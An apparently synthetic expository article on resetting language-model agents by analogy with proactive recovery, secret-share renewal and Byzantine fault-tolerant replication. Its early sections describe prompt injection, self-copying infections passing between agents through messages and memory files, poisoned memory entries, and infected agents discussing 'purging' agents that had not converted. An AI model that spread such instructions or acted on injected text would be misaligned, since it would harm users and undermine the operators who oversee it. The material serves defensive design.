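# Resetting language-model agents on the model of proactive recovery and software rejuvenation

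## What is an agent reset meant to cure?

An agent reset ends the run of a language-model agent and starts the agent again from a specified clean state. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, instructions and stored notes, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. The practice resembles an older one in computer engineering. Operators of long-lived systems restart machines on a schedule, even when nothing looks wrong, because an intruder may go unnoticed and because programs that run for a long time tend to degrade. Since the early 1990s, researchers have developed this idea for secrets split across several servers, services that run as several copies, aging programs and single components of larger programs. It is much less clear how well it suits agents, which keep their state in different places than servers do and can pick up a fault by reading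 a message.

### Six coding agents and a whale project

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, set up teams of six coding agents that shared a workspace and took subtasks from a common queue. The agents could write files, keep a memory file and send each other private messages. The researchers altered one agent's instructions to give it an enthusiasm for whale welfare and a drive to spread that enthusiasm, and left the agent only the messaging tool. Each agent ran for 30 turns.

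In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the other five agents began with ordinary programming work. The first agent's messages drew them into a conversation about whales, and soon agents that had started clean were sending whale-project specifications to each other. They wrote code for translating whale calls and recorded the project in their memory files. They also planned to contact marine researchers but had no email tool.

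Harmful ideas spread less well than the harmless one about whales. An ideology of AI supremacy took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but not at all among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited." Their second experiment is more relevant to resets because the agents, which met in pairs to exchange messages, lost their entire context after every session. Ideas that the researchers had bred for this setting still passed down chains of ten encounters, because each agent that received them wrote them into files that it would read at the start of its next session.

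### Where an infection sits

The parts of an agent differ in how long they last. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. The instructions are the operator's standing directions. The context is the text the model processes to produce its next output, made up of the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. Stored notes are kept outside the context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, for instance, describes a directory of files that the model can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. Tools let the agent act, through a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment service. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also includes the links to other agents and the software that connects all the parts.

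All of these parts feed text into the context, which makes prompt injection possible. Someone plants an instruction in a document, web page or email, the agent reads it during a task, and the planted instruction overrides the original request. In principle, an agent should trust the developer most, then the operator, then the user, and text from the outside world least. Chu finds that most agent software in effect treats outside text as highly trusted. Tool results typically return to the context without a label marking them as data rather than instructions.

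An injection becomes an infection when it also makes the agent pass the same influence to other agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on teams arranged in a line, where only the first agent read the poisoned document. When agents saw only part of the preceding conversation, an instruction that did not copy itself spread poorly beyond the second agent, while a self-copying one could continue down the line. Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One infected agent could infect a whole town of 10 by about the fifth turn and a town of 20 by about the sixth, but only when the infection also raised its own importance ranking in the agents' memories. Otherwise, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

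None of this changes the model's weights. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes infection as a change in the course of a session while the model stays fixed. The researchers ran four model set-ups through 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents carried out harmful actions in 0 to 5% of cases. When the researchers inserted another session's unsafe work in progress into the context, the figure rose to between 40 and 95%. The study did not measure how often such exposure occurs in practice. The contrast explains the appeal of a reset, because the same model behaves well again once the bad context is removed. In this account, though, the model is then just as susceptible as before.

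### Intruders and wear

Restarts also address a second problem, which doesn't involve an attacker. Long-running programs fail to release memory, hold on to locked files and accumulate rounding errors. Castelli, Harper and colleagues, in *Proactive management of software aging* (2001), cite the Patriot missile system, whose operators were advised to restart it after every eight hours of running. They did not, and people died in a failure that a restart might have prevented. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues named the remedy, which is to stop the program gracefully and immediately restart it in a clean internal state.

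Agents degrade in their own way. VentureBeat has reported that they forget some instructions the longer they run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and how engineers responded by adding context resets to the surrounding software. It also warns that such fixes become outdated as models improve.

Wear usually leaves traces. Memory use climbs, and a monitor can extrapolate the curve and call for a restart before the memory runs out, which is what Castelli and colleagues built at IBM. Waiting for a sign is reasonable there. An intruder, on the other hand, has every reason to give no sign. A machine under hostile control "may appear to behave properly even when broken," as Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000), put it. If operators restart only the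 machines that look sick, an attacker can collect healthy-looking ones until there are enough to take over the service. Castro and Liskov's system therefore restores every machine periodically, whatever the detectors report. (The same restarts also clear memory leaks.)

Against attacks that are hard to detect, cleaning agents without waiting for detection has the same justification as it has for servers, provided that the cleaning reaches the agents' memory. Chu describes such an attack, in which an entry planted in an agent's memory in one session takes effect in another, perhaps weeks later. The write and the later read both look normal, and no single session contains evidence of both. The infections in the *Mind Viruses* experiments were easier to spot. Agents dropped their tasks and filled their memory files with a recognizable mixture of mysticism and science fiction, and a simple monitor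 might well have caught the infections.

### How many faulty machines can a group stand?

Suppose several machines have to agree on something, such as the order in which to carry out customers' requests, and an attacker controls some of them. The attacker can make a machine send "yes" to one neighbor and "no" to another, whereas a crashed machine only stops responding. Engineers call a failure a Byzantine fault when the faulty component may behave in any way at all. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city, some of them traitors.

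In the smallest case, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare what they heard. Lieutenant 1 has received "attack," but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat." Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the cases apart, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" must retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. The same limit applies to larger groups. If some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could each play the parts of m of them and solve the three-general case, which is impossible. Agreement among n machines, m of them faulty, therefore requires n ≥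 3m + 1, meaning fewer than a third can be faulty.

That proof assumes messages whose content the sender controls completely. Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures nobody can forge, loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. But the one-third limit returns on networks where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. If f of the n machines may be faulty, a machine cannot wait for more than n − f answers, because the faulty machines may never reply. The missing answers may instead belong to healthy machines that are slow, in which case f of the answers received are false. The n − 2f honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f.

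Any such limit is weak if it has to hold for the life of the system, because captured machines can accumulate. If an attacker captures one machine a month and never loses any, a group of 10 machines, which tolerates three faulty ones, fails in the fourth month. A group of 100 tolerates 33 and fails in the thirty-fourth. Each extra month requires three more machines, so lasting five years takes 181. If the operators instead restore every machine once a month, a captured machine stays captured for a month at most, and the attacker never holds more than two at a time. Seven machines are then enough for as long as the attacker's pace stays the same.

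Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) turned this idea into a formal model in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. Their mobile adversary has a fixed number of "pebbles" and may place them on any machines in the network in every round. The adversary fully controls any machine with a pebble on it. When it lifts the pebble, the machine reboots from read-only memory, with its working memory erased and a fresh supply of random numbers. The adversary may reach every machine over time, since the pebbles only limit how many it controls in each round. Ostrovsky and Yung proved that the network can keep a shared database correct and secret so long as the pebbles cover no more than a certain constant fraction of the machines at once.

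Later designs kept the limit on faults per period. Castro and Liskov's service survives any number of faults over its lifetime if fewer than a third of its machines become faulty within a "window of vulnerability," which can be a few minutes long. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applies the limit to servers that hold shares of a secret. The servers renew the shares so that stolen ones go out of date.

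Agents may not meet the conditions of the 1991 proof. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that cleaning keeps pace with infection, and they call the situation hopeless if it does not. Their machines must also exchange messages constantly to repair one another's data, and the restricted form of those messages keeps them from carrying the virus. Agents exchange free text, so a team that updated a restored member by message would be using the same channel through which the whale project spread. The steady pace of one capture a month is also doubtful, because agents that run on the same weights share the same weaknesses, and a message that converts one may convert the rest within minutes.

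### Resetting by the clock or on suspicion

A scheduled reset happens at a set time, and a triggered reset follows a sign of trouble. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, argue for using both. Byzantine faults can't in general be detected perfectly, because what counts as malicious depends on the application's purpose, so scheduled resets are needed to remove dormant intruders. But with scheduled resets alone, a visibly misbehaving machine can flood the network until its next reset.

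Their design therefore lets machines report one another as faulty. If up to f machines may be faulty, an early reset requires reports from f + 1 machines, because at least one of them must be healthy. The reset can go ahead at once if all f + 1 report a definite detection. If some of them only suspect a fault, the reset waits for a time slot in which the service can do without the suspected machine, since that machine may turn out to be healthy.

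Agents need that safeguard at least as much. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments with harmful ideologies, infected agents discussed "purging" those that had not converted. If any single agent could trigger another's reset, infected agents could have healthy ones reset. Requiring f + 1 accusers prevents this only while no more than f agents are infected. A mostly infected team would need resets that are triggered from outside the team or run on a schedule.

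### Coverage, frequency and loss

Whether a reset can protect an agent depends partly on which parts of the agent it restores. A reset cleans only what it replaces from the clean image, the trusted copy of weights, code, instructions and settings. A poisoned memory file that survives the restart is a persistent carrier, because the fresh agent reads it and is infected again. Carriers can also exist outside memory files.

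Resets must also be frequent enough to make an infection decline, because agents can reinfect each other between resets. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of infection through shared memory, each agent infected early in a run infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, though the estimate rests on three runs per model. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each infected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned up in each cycle of interaction. The share of infected agents settles near 95%, even with the most resistant model in the study.

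Every reset also discards work. A fresh session has no memory of earlier ones, which Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, counts as part of the main difficulty with long-running agents. A rebooted server can fetch missing data from other copies of the service, but an agent halfway through tracking down a bug usually has no copy with a record of what it has already ruled out. It can leave notes for the next session, but the whale project also used notes to outlast its hosts' contexts. How much useful state can an agent keep across a reset without also keeping the infection?

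## How can a shared secret survive an attacker who moves between machines?

Some state has to outlive every reset. A certification authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, may sign with one key for years, and it can't change that key without telling everyone who checks its signatures. If the key is stored on one server, a single break-in exposes it. Copying the key to several servers guards against loss but gives an attacker more places to steal it from. Secret sharing instead gives each server a number that is useless on its own, and a large enough group of servers can combine their numbers to recover the key.

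### Splitting a secret

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. A trusted dealer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret and has a random slope, then gives each server the line's height at a different horizontal position. Two servers can reconstruct the line and read off the secret. A single server can't, because exactly one line joins its point to each possible secret.

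The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x. Server 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10, server 2 receives 2, the remainder of 13, and server 3 receives 5, the remainder of 16. On any line, the height at 0 is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2, so servers 1 and 2 compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, whose remainder is the secret, 7.

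To require more servers, a dealer uses a polynomial of degree k instead of a line. Any k + 1 shares then recover the secret, and k shares reveal nothing about it. Real systems use a very large prime in place of 11.

An attacker can still collect k + 1 shares one by one, so Herzberg and colleagues renew the shares without changing the secret. If a secret has to last five years and the servers renew their shares weekly, the attacker has one week, instead of five years, to break into k + 1 servers.

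### Renewing the shares

At the start of each period, every server picks a random polynomial of degree k whose constant term is zero. It evaluates the polynomial at each server's number and sends each server its result privately. Every server adds what it receives to its old share, then erases the old share and all the intermediate numbers. Every polynomial is zero at x = 0, so adding them doesn't change the secret.

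In the example, suppose server 1 picks 5x, server 2 picks 2x and server 3 picks 8x. The sum is 15x, which is 4x modulo 11.

| Server | Old share | From server 1 | From server 2 | From server 3 | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x. Servers 1 and 2 now compute 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. But an attacker who copied server 1's share last week (10) and breaks into server 2 this week (also 10) gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, which is wrong. The two stolen numbers don't rule out any secret, because for every possible secret there is an old line that fits the first number and a new line that fits the second.

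An attacker who is on a server during the renewal is more dangerous. On server 1, such an attacker would see that the updates add up to 4. Because the update line passes through zero, this one point determines the whole update, 4x. The attacker could then bring an old share stolen from server 2 up to date (2 + 8 = 10), combine it with server 1's new share and recover the secret, 7. This is why Herzberg and colleagues count a server that is corrupted during an update as corrupted in both the period before and the period after. By that count, the attacker in this example would have held two servers in the old period, one more than the scheme allows.

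Cryptographers still use this kind of refresh. *Pivot* (2026) uses it to protect a master key that several servers hold jointly, and notes that one honest server's contribution is enough to randomize the update. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies it to shared keys for a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. However, in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (2007), Nikov, Nikova and Preneel described two kinds of attack on the refresh in a setting where security must hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They concluded that neither this refresh nor the main alternative is secure against a mobile adversary. The full 1995 protocol, by contrast, assumes an attacker with limited computing power.

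### Giving a rebooted server its share back

A reboot can erase a server's share, and an intruder can overwrite it. If nobody repaired the damage, an attacker could gradually destroy the secret by ruining n − k of the n shares. But if the other servers sent the rebooted server their shares so that it could recover its own, it would learn the secret.

The helping servers hide their shares by adding a random polynomial that is zero at the rebooted server's number. Suppose server 3 has lost its share. Servers 1 and 2 jointly generate a random line that is zero at x = 3, such as 2(x − 3). Modulo 11, its value is 7 at server 1 and 9 at server 2. Server 1 adds 7 to its share of 3 and sends 10. Server 2 adds 9 to its share of 10 and sends 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Server 3 draws the line through these two points and finds that its value at 3 is 6, the lost share. The line's value at zero is 1, from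 which server 3 learns nothing about the secret, 7. Neither helper learns the lost share, because each sees only its own share and its part of the mask.

An altered share is harder to notice than a missing one, so every server keeps a kind of fingerprint of every other server's share. Nobody can feasibly calculate a share from its fingerprint. At each update, the servers compare their lists of fingerprints and accept the majority's version. If the fingerprint of a server's own share differs from that version, the server goes through recovery.

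### Catching a server that cheats

One malicious server could ruin a renewal by dealing a polynomial whose constant term isn't zero. If server 1 dealt 1 + 5x instead of 5x, the secret would change from 7 to 8. To prevent this, Herzberg and colleagues adapt a check by Paul Feldman that uses the same fingerprints. The servers agree on a base number, here 2, and calculate its powers modulo a second prime, here 23. These two numbers fit the example because the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps.

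Server 1 publishes 2⁵, which is 9 modulo 23, as a commitment to the coefficient 5. Server 3 should privately receive 5 × 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Server 3 checks that 2⁴ equals 9³ modulo 23, and both are 16. If server 1 had dealt 1 + 5x, server 3 would have received 5, and the check would have failed because 2⁵ is 9, not 16. The equation includes no constant term, so only polynomials with a zero constant can pass. Anyone can work back from 9 to 5 with numbers this small, but the real scheme uses enormous primes and assumes that nobody can.

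A server that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation. The accused server can defend itself by revealing the number it sent and the random values it used to encrypt that number. Everyone can then check whether these match the encrypted message on record and whether the number satisfies the equation. If both checks pass, the servers mark the accuser as bad; otherwise, they mark the accused. They leave a bad server's polynomial out of the sum and alert the operators, who may reboot the server. One accuser is enough because the other servers can verify the accusation, whereas Sousa and colleagues' design needs f + 1 accusers.

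### What the machines must be able to do

The guarantee requires fewer than half of the servers to be corrupted in any period. It also requires a reboot to remove the intruder completely. Herzberg and colleagues leave this to the operators, who must install the right programs and the other servers' public keys but never see a secret. Old shares must be erased everywhere, because a backup that still contained last month's shares would let an attacker go on collecting them. Each server also needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. Someone who could predict them all could calculate the updates and use them to keep a stolen share current from period to period.

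A recovered server must also be able to prove its identity. Servers sign and decrypt messages with private keys, so an intruder who has copied a server's key can still impersonate it after a reboot. In the 1995 design, each server makes a new pair of keys at every update and signs the new public key with the old private one. An intruder can use the stolen key to sign a false replacement, but the real server also announces its own, and the two conflicting announcements prove the theft. The operators then reboot the server, which generates a new key pair internally, and the other servers must install the new public key.

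Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, argues that repairing a machine does not recover it if an attacker knows its keys. The machine needs new keys, which in effect give it a new identity, so one may as well treat it as a new server. Schultz's protocol therefore lets the old group pass the secret to a different group of machines.

Keeping the key in special hardware solves only part of the problem. *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* (Falk, Noble and Rabin, 2023) considers small signing devices, such as a YubiKey or the Secure Enclave in an iPhone, that sign messages without ever releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server can still have the device sign new keys in advance and keep the signed keys until after the reboot. To prevent this, the paper has the other servers send a fresh random number in each period. The device must sign the new key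 together with that number, which nobody could have known earlier.

### Networks without a common clock

Herzberg and colleagues assume that servers share a clock and that broadcast messages arrive instantly. Internet delays have no fixed limit, so the other servers can't conclude that an accused server misbehaved just because they haven't received its defense.

*APSS* (Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, 2005) presents a way to refresh the secret in such networks. As Schultz describes it, the method splits the secret separately for every possible group of k + 1 servers, and the number of groups grows rapidly. There are 6 groups with 4 servers, one of them faulty, 210 with 10 servers and three faulty, and 50,388 with 19 servers and six faulty. In one implementation, the total traffic was 47 kilobytes for one faulty server, 3.4 megabytes for two and 220 megabytes for three. Schultz thinks a realistic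 system has to tolerate at least six faulty servers.

Cachin, Kursawe, Lysyanskaya and Strobl had published a more efficient method in 2002. Each server treats its share as a secret and splits it among the group. In the example, the secret is twice server 1's share minus server 2's share, so each server doubles the piece it receives from server 1, subtracts the piece it receives from server 2, and gets a new share of the secret, 7. Falk and colleagues put this method's communication at about n³ per server in a group of n servers.

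Without a clock, servers also finish a period at different times, and Schultz describes an attack that exploits the gap:

1. The attacker steals k shares and cuts one honest server off from the network.
2. The others renew their shares, erase the old ones and move on.
3. The attacker captures k more of them, which the rules allow because a new period has begun.
4. All 2k captured servers pretend to the isolated one that the old period is still running, and lead it through a renewal whose random numbers the attacker knows.

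The isolated server's messages then reveal its old share, which completes the attacker's set of shares. Schultz's defense is to have every server change its signing key at the end of each period so that it can no longer sign anything dated to an earlier one. Issuing new keys isn't enough if a server that hasn't learned of the change still accepts signatures made with the old ones.

Falk and colleagues reduce the communication needed for renewal by having each server send messages only to a fixed number of neighbors, however large the group, instead of to every other server as in earlier protocols. The resulting network has few links but is hard to split apart. In the simplest version, the shares add up to the secret. To renew them, each server splits its share into pieces, sends these to its neighbors, and adds up the pieces it receives to get its new share. The secret stays hidden as long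 as some chain of honest servers, each passing a piece to the next, runs from the first period to the latest. The attacker never sees the numbers along that chain, and shifting them all by the same amount would change the secret without changing anything the attacker has seen. With 22 neighbors per server, the secret can stay hidden even if 40% of the servers are corrupted in every period.

That version hides the secret but doesn't protect it from damage, since one false number spoils the sum. The version that does both tolerates only about √n corrupted servers. By the paper's comparison, tolerating 10 corrupted servers at a time takes somewhat more than 200 servers, against 21 for the 1995 protocol. The paper argues that renewals can happen more often when they take fewer resources, which leaves the attacker less time per period.

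### Replacing an agent's keys

Few language-model agents hold a share of a split secret, but many hold access tokens and keys for code repositories, cloud services and payment systems. Suppose an operator resets an infected agent by restoring its code, instructions and settings from the clean image and emptying its context and notes. If the agent leaked its token the day before, the attacker can still use it to act in the agent's name, without the agent's involvement. If the token is among the settings in the clean image, every reset restores the stolen token.

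*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that agents mostly use the same secrets as human developers, and that anyone who obtains a copy can use it from any machine. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files for such servers, and 2,117 of them were valid. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent software still has no standard practice for protecting credentials.

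If the replacement is incomplete, an attacker can return, as happened with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged token from the project. The maintainers replaced their credentials on March 1 but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On March 19, the attackers used the credentials that still worked to publish malicious versions of the scanner, which stole credentials from the people who ran them. Three days later, the attackers got in again. Microsoft (2026) also traces the March 19 attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

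The reset has to cancel every credential the agent could have read. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, allows old and new keys to overlap during routine replacement, to avoid downtime, but requires revocation to take effect immediately. A reset meant to drive out an undetected intruder should revoke the old keys immediately, even when the reset is routine, because a stolen key would still work during an overlap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists memory poisoning, leaked credentials and detected injections among the reasons to revoke an agent's access. But copying a token may leave no trace on the agent, so scheduled resets should replace credentials even when there is no evidence of theft.

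Restoring an old copy of an agent carries further risks. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show that if a system activates the new agent and retires the old one in separate steps, a crash in between can leave both with permission to act. Restoring an identical earlier copy can also revive permissions that had ended. For example, an agent that has spent 60 of its 100 units of budget might get the full 100 again after a reset. To prevent these problems, Zhu and Wang swap the agents in one indivisible step, give the restored copy a new identity, and keep the record of spending outside the agent. Canceling an agent's authority also cancels any authority it has passed on to its successors, which blocks a trick similar to the one with keys signed in advance. Their prototype passed all 16 of its crash tests, although it controls only actions that go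 through its own checkpoint.

Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage when a cancellation fails. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a life of about five minutes, though each renewal adds some delay. Ganesan proposes keeping the keys out of the agent's reach, in secure hardware controlled by a separate program, and using cloud credentials that last for a single task. Nobody has yet built the full design. An infected agent would have no key to leak, but it could still get that program to carry out any permitted action, just as an intruder can make a signing device sign.

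### What has no equivalent form

Share renewal works because many different sets of shares can encode the same secret. If the secret is 7, for example, eleven lines modulo 11 cross the vertical axis there, and the servers can move from one line to another without anyone reading the secret. Rewording an agent's notes doesn't give the same protection, because the notes are useful for their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. If the agent has found that a bug appears only when two programs write to the same file, an attacker who copied the notes still knows this after the agent rewords them. The rewording may also preserve a planted instruction.

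Recovery has no close counterpart for agents either. A rebooted server can regain exactly the share it lost because the remaining shares determine it, and a wrong share can be detected from the fingerprints. An agent's lost memory file can't be reconstructed from other agents' notes, and there is no equation for distinguishing a sound entry from a poisoned one. An agent's credentials are the closest thing it has to a share, because the operator can replace one random string with another that opens the same account, and the attacker's copy stops working.

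## How can a replicated service reboot its machines and keep running?

A share of a secret is a single number, which the other servers can help a rebooted server work out again. A file service is harder to recover because it may hold gigabytes of data that change with every request, and its users expect answers even while one of its machines is rebooting. In 2000, Castro and Liskov built a file service that could keep answering during a reboot. They described the method more fully two years later in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*.

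### Several machines that act as one

The service uses state-machine replication. Every machine holds a full copy of the data and carries out the same operations in the same order. If the machines start with the same data, and an operation on the same data always gives the same result, the healthy machines' copies stay identical. A client accepts an answer once f + 1 machines have returned it, because at most f machines are faulty.

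The difficult part is agreeing on the order of requests. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests arrive, one to deposit $50 and one to add 10% interest. Depositing first leaves $165, and adding the interest first leaves $160. One machine, the primary, therefore numbers the requests. A faulty primary might tell some machines that the deposit is number 1 and others that the interest is. To prevent this, a machine in a group of four accepts a number only when three machines, including itself, have confirmed it for the same request. Any two groups of three share at least two machines. At least one of those two is healthy, and a healthy machine wouldn't confirm the same number for both requests. A second round of confirmations preserves the order if the primary stalls and the other machines replace it.

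After every 128 requests, the machines also compare fingerprints, short codes that change if the machines' data change. When three of the four machines report the same fingerprint, that version of the data becomes a checkpoint, and the machines delete their logs of earlier requests.

### A reboot that an intruder can't refuse

Nobody knows whether a machine due for a reboot is healthy. If it is, destroying its data in the reboot may bring the number of failures above what the service can tolerate. If it isn't, an attacker may control its data and keys. Castro and Liskov therefore let the machine keep its data and continue working during recovery, except while it reboots, but limit the harm it can do until the other machines have helped it check everything.

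Recovery begins with a watchdog timer, hardware that interrupts the machine at fixed intervals and hands control to a small recovery program in read-only memory. An attacker must not be able to change the timer's rate without physical access to the machine. If ordinary software kept the schedule, an intruder who controlled the machine could cancel the reboot.

The recovery program saves the data and the log to disk, then reboots the machine with clean code. The code can sit on a disk that a physical switch makes read-only, or the recovery program can check the code against a fingerprint in read-only memory and fetch a good copy from the other machines if the two don't match. Without this protection, the reboot could start the intruder's program again. A primary that is about to reboot tells the other machines to switch to the next primary, so they don't have to wait until they detect that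 it has stopped responding.

The machine now runs correct code, but the intruder may have copied the keys that authenticate its messages. Each machine chooses the keys that the others must use to send it messages, so the rebooted machine announces new ones and rejects messages that use the old ones. If it kept the old keys, the intruder could impersonate the other machines and block the recovery. A separate secure chip, which never releases its private key, signs the announcement along with a counter that only goes up. Any false announcements that the intruder had the chip sign in advance carry lower numbers, so the other machines reject them once the real one has arrived.

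All machines also change their keys on a regular schedule. When they do, they discard incomplete sets of confirmations. Suppose machine A is compromised on Monday, sends a false confirmation and recovers, and machine B does the same on Tuesday. Only one machine was faulty at any time, but a machine that kept both messages would have two of the three confirmations it needs, both of them false.

An intruder may also have planted log entries for requests far in the future. The rebooted machine queries the others about their progress through the requests, calculates a limit from their replies and deletes any entries beyond it. Otherwise, it could keep sending false messages long after its reboot.

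Next, the rebooted machine sends a recovery request, which the others number and process like a client's request. Each of them issues new keys of its own when it carries out the request. The rebooted machine's earlier announcement protected only the messages it receives, so these new keys are needed to stop an attacker with the old ones from forging messages from it. The request also sets a recovery point, a place in the sequence of requests beyond which the others will accept no such forgeries. The others ignore a second recovery request that comes too soon, because a faulty machine could otherwise keep them busy with endless recoveries.

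In the last step, the machine checks its data against the other machines' data. It divides the data into 4-kilobyte pages and gives each a fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints into one for each group of pages, and combines those in turn until a single fingerprint covers all the data. Once f + 1 machines agree on that top fingerprint, the machine can verify all the fingerprints below it, and it fetches only the pages that are damaged or out of date. It can get a page from a single untrusted machine, because a false page wouldn't match its fingerprint. Without this step, the clean code would keep serving whatever the intruder had written into the data, such as a false account balance. The recovery ends when the machine holds a correct checkpoint at or beyond the recovery point.

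### How long is the window of vulnerability?

Castro and Liskov's guarantee holds if no more than f machines fail within any period of length

T_v = 2T_k + T_r

Here, T_k is the longest time between key changes, and T_r is the longest time from a machine's failure to the end of its recovery. T_k counts twice because, during a change of primary, a machine may accept a message that it can't authenticate itself if f + 1 others confirm it. The messages it combines can therefore span up to 2T_k.

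T_r depends mainly on the timer, because an intruder who breaks in just after one recovery can stay until the next one is complete. Zhao's *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) therefore replaces T_r with the timer's interval plus the duration of a recovery. In one of Castro and Liskov's experiments, a recovery took up to 43 seconds. Four machines that recover one after another need 4 × 43 = 172 seconds, and Castro and Liskov set the timer to 210 seconds to leave some slack. Changing the keys every 15 seconds adds 2 × 15 = 30 seconds, for a total of 240 seconds, the 4 minutes they report. Zhao's version adds the final recovery, which brings the total to 283 seconds. Larger groups also need four rounds, because 3f + 1 machines can recover f at a time.

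In the experiments, Castro and Liskov ran the file service on four workstations with 600-megahertz processors on an isolated network. A client ran a standard benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling source code. They simulated the timer, the secure chip and the read-only memory in software. They simulated a reboot by making the machine sleep for 30 seconds, or for one second to represent a specially configured machine.

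| Size of file system | Reboot | Longest recovery | Timer interval | Reported window | Benchmark without recoveries | Benchmark with recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 205 MB | 30 s | 43 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 381 s | 444 s (+16%) |
| 205 MB | 1 s | 13 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 381 s | 482 s (+27%) |
| 1 GB | 30 s | 144 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2,203 s | 2,258 s (+2%) |

Castro and Liskov summarize the normal range as 2 to 10 minutes. The slowdown stays modest because only one machine recovers at a time and a change of primary is quick. An ordinary Linux file server with no replication finished the smaller benchmark in 332 seconds, so replication and recovery together added about a third to the running time. The benchmarks measured the slowdown but didn't test whether recovery would remove a real intruder.

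Rebooting took most of the recovery time with the smaller file system, but with the larger one, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds. A service with much more data would therefore have a longer window, unless it could avoid checking everything. Castro and Liskov suggest regularly backing up the data to a write-protected disk, so that a machine has to check only the pages that have changed since the last backup.

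Much of the speed comes from authenticating messages with secret keys shared between pairs of machines, which is far faster than using public-key signatures. When Castro and Liskov used signatures for four of the main message types, the smaller benchmark took 12 times as long. But only the machine that holds the other copy of a shared key can verify a message authenticated with it, and only until the keys change. Castro and Liskov therefore had to redesign the change of primary, which had relied on machines sending each other signed proof.

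### When recovery runs late

The window can't be shorter than the slowest recovery. An attacker who floods the network can delay a recovering machine's exchanges with the others, and Castro and Liskov concede that they can't guarantee a limit on the window during such an attack. They propose that the other machines time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long. The machines could then stop serving clients and finish the recovery over a private network. This interrupts the service, but an attacker who can block a recovery can also block clients' requests.

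The service must make some assumption about timing. Compromised machines can delete their copies of the data, so only a limited number can be allowed to fail before the first ones have recovered. Sousa and colleagues point out that if nothing limits delays, a compromised machine can put off its own recovery, for instance by slowing its clock, until the attacker has captured more than f machines.

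Sousa and colleagues give each machine a small trusted component, such as a smart card or a separate circuit board with a real-time operating system. These components run the recovery schedule and communicate over their own isolated network, while the service can use a network of any speed. An attacker who floods the service's network therefore can't disturb the schedule. The guarantee depends on the trusted components, which Sousa and colleagues assume may crash but never behave maliciously.

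A fixed timer can also be too short when the service is busy. Zhao found that when eight clients were using a service, copying 5 megabytes of its data to a fresh machine took longer than the 10 seconds that Zhao's calculations allowed for a recovery. If recoveries overrun, too many machines may be recovering at once, and the service can stop even though nobody has attacked it. In Zhao's design, the machines instead agree on when to start each round of recoveries, so a slow round delays the next one. This protects the service's availability, but the window of vulnerability grows with the load, which an attacker may be able to increase.

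### Covering for absent machines

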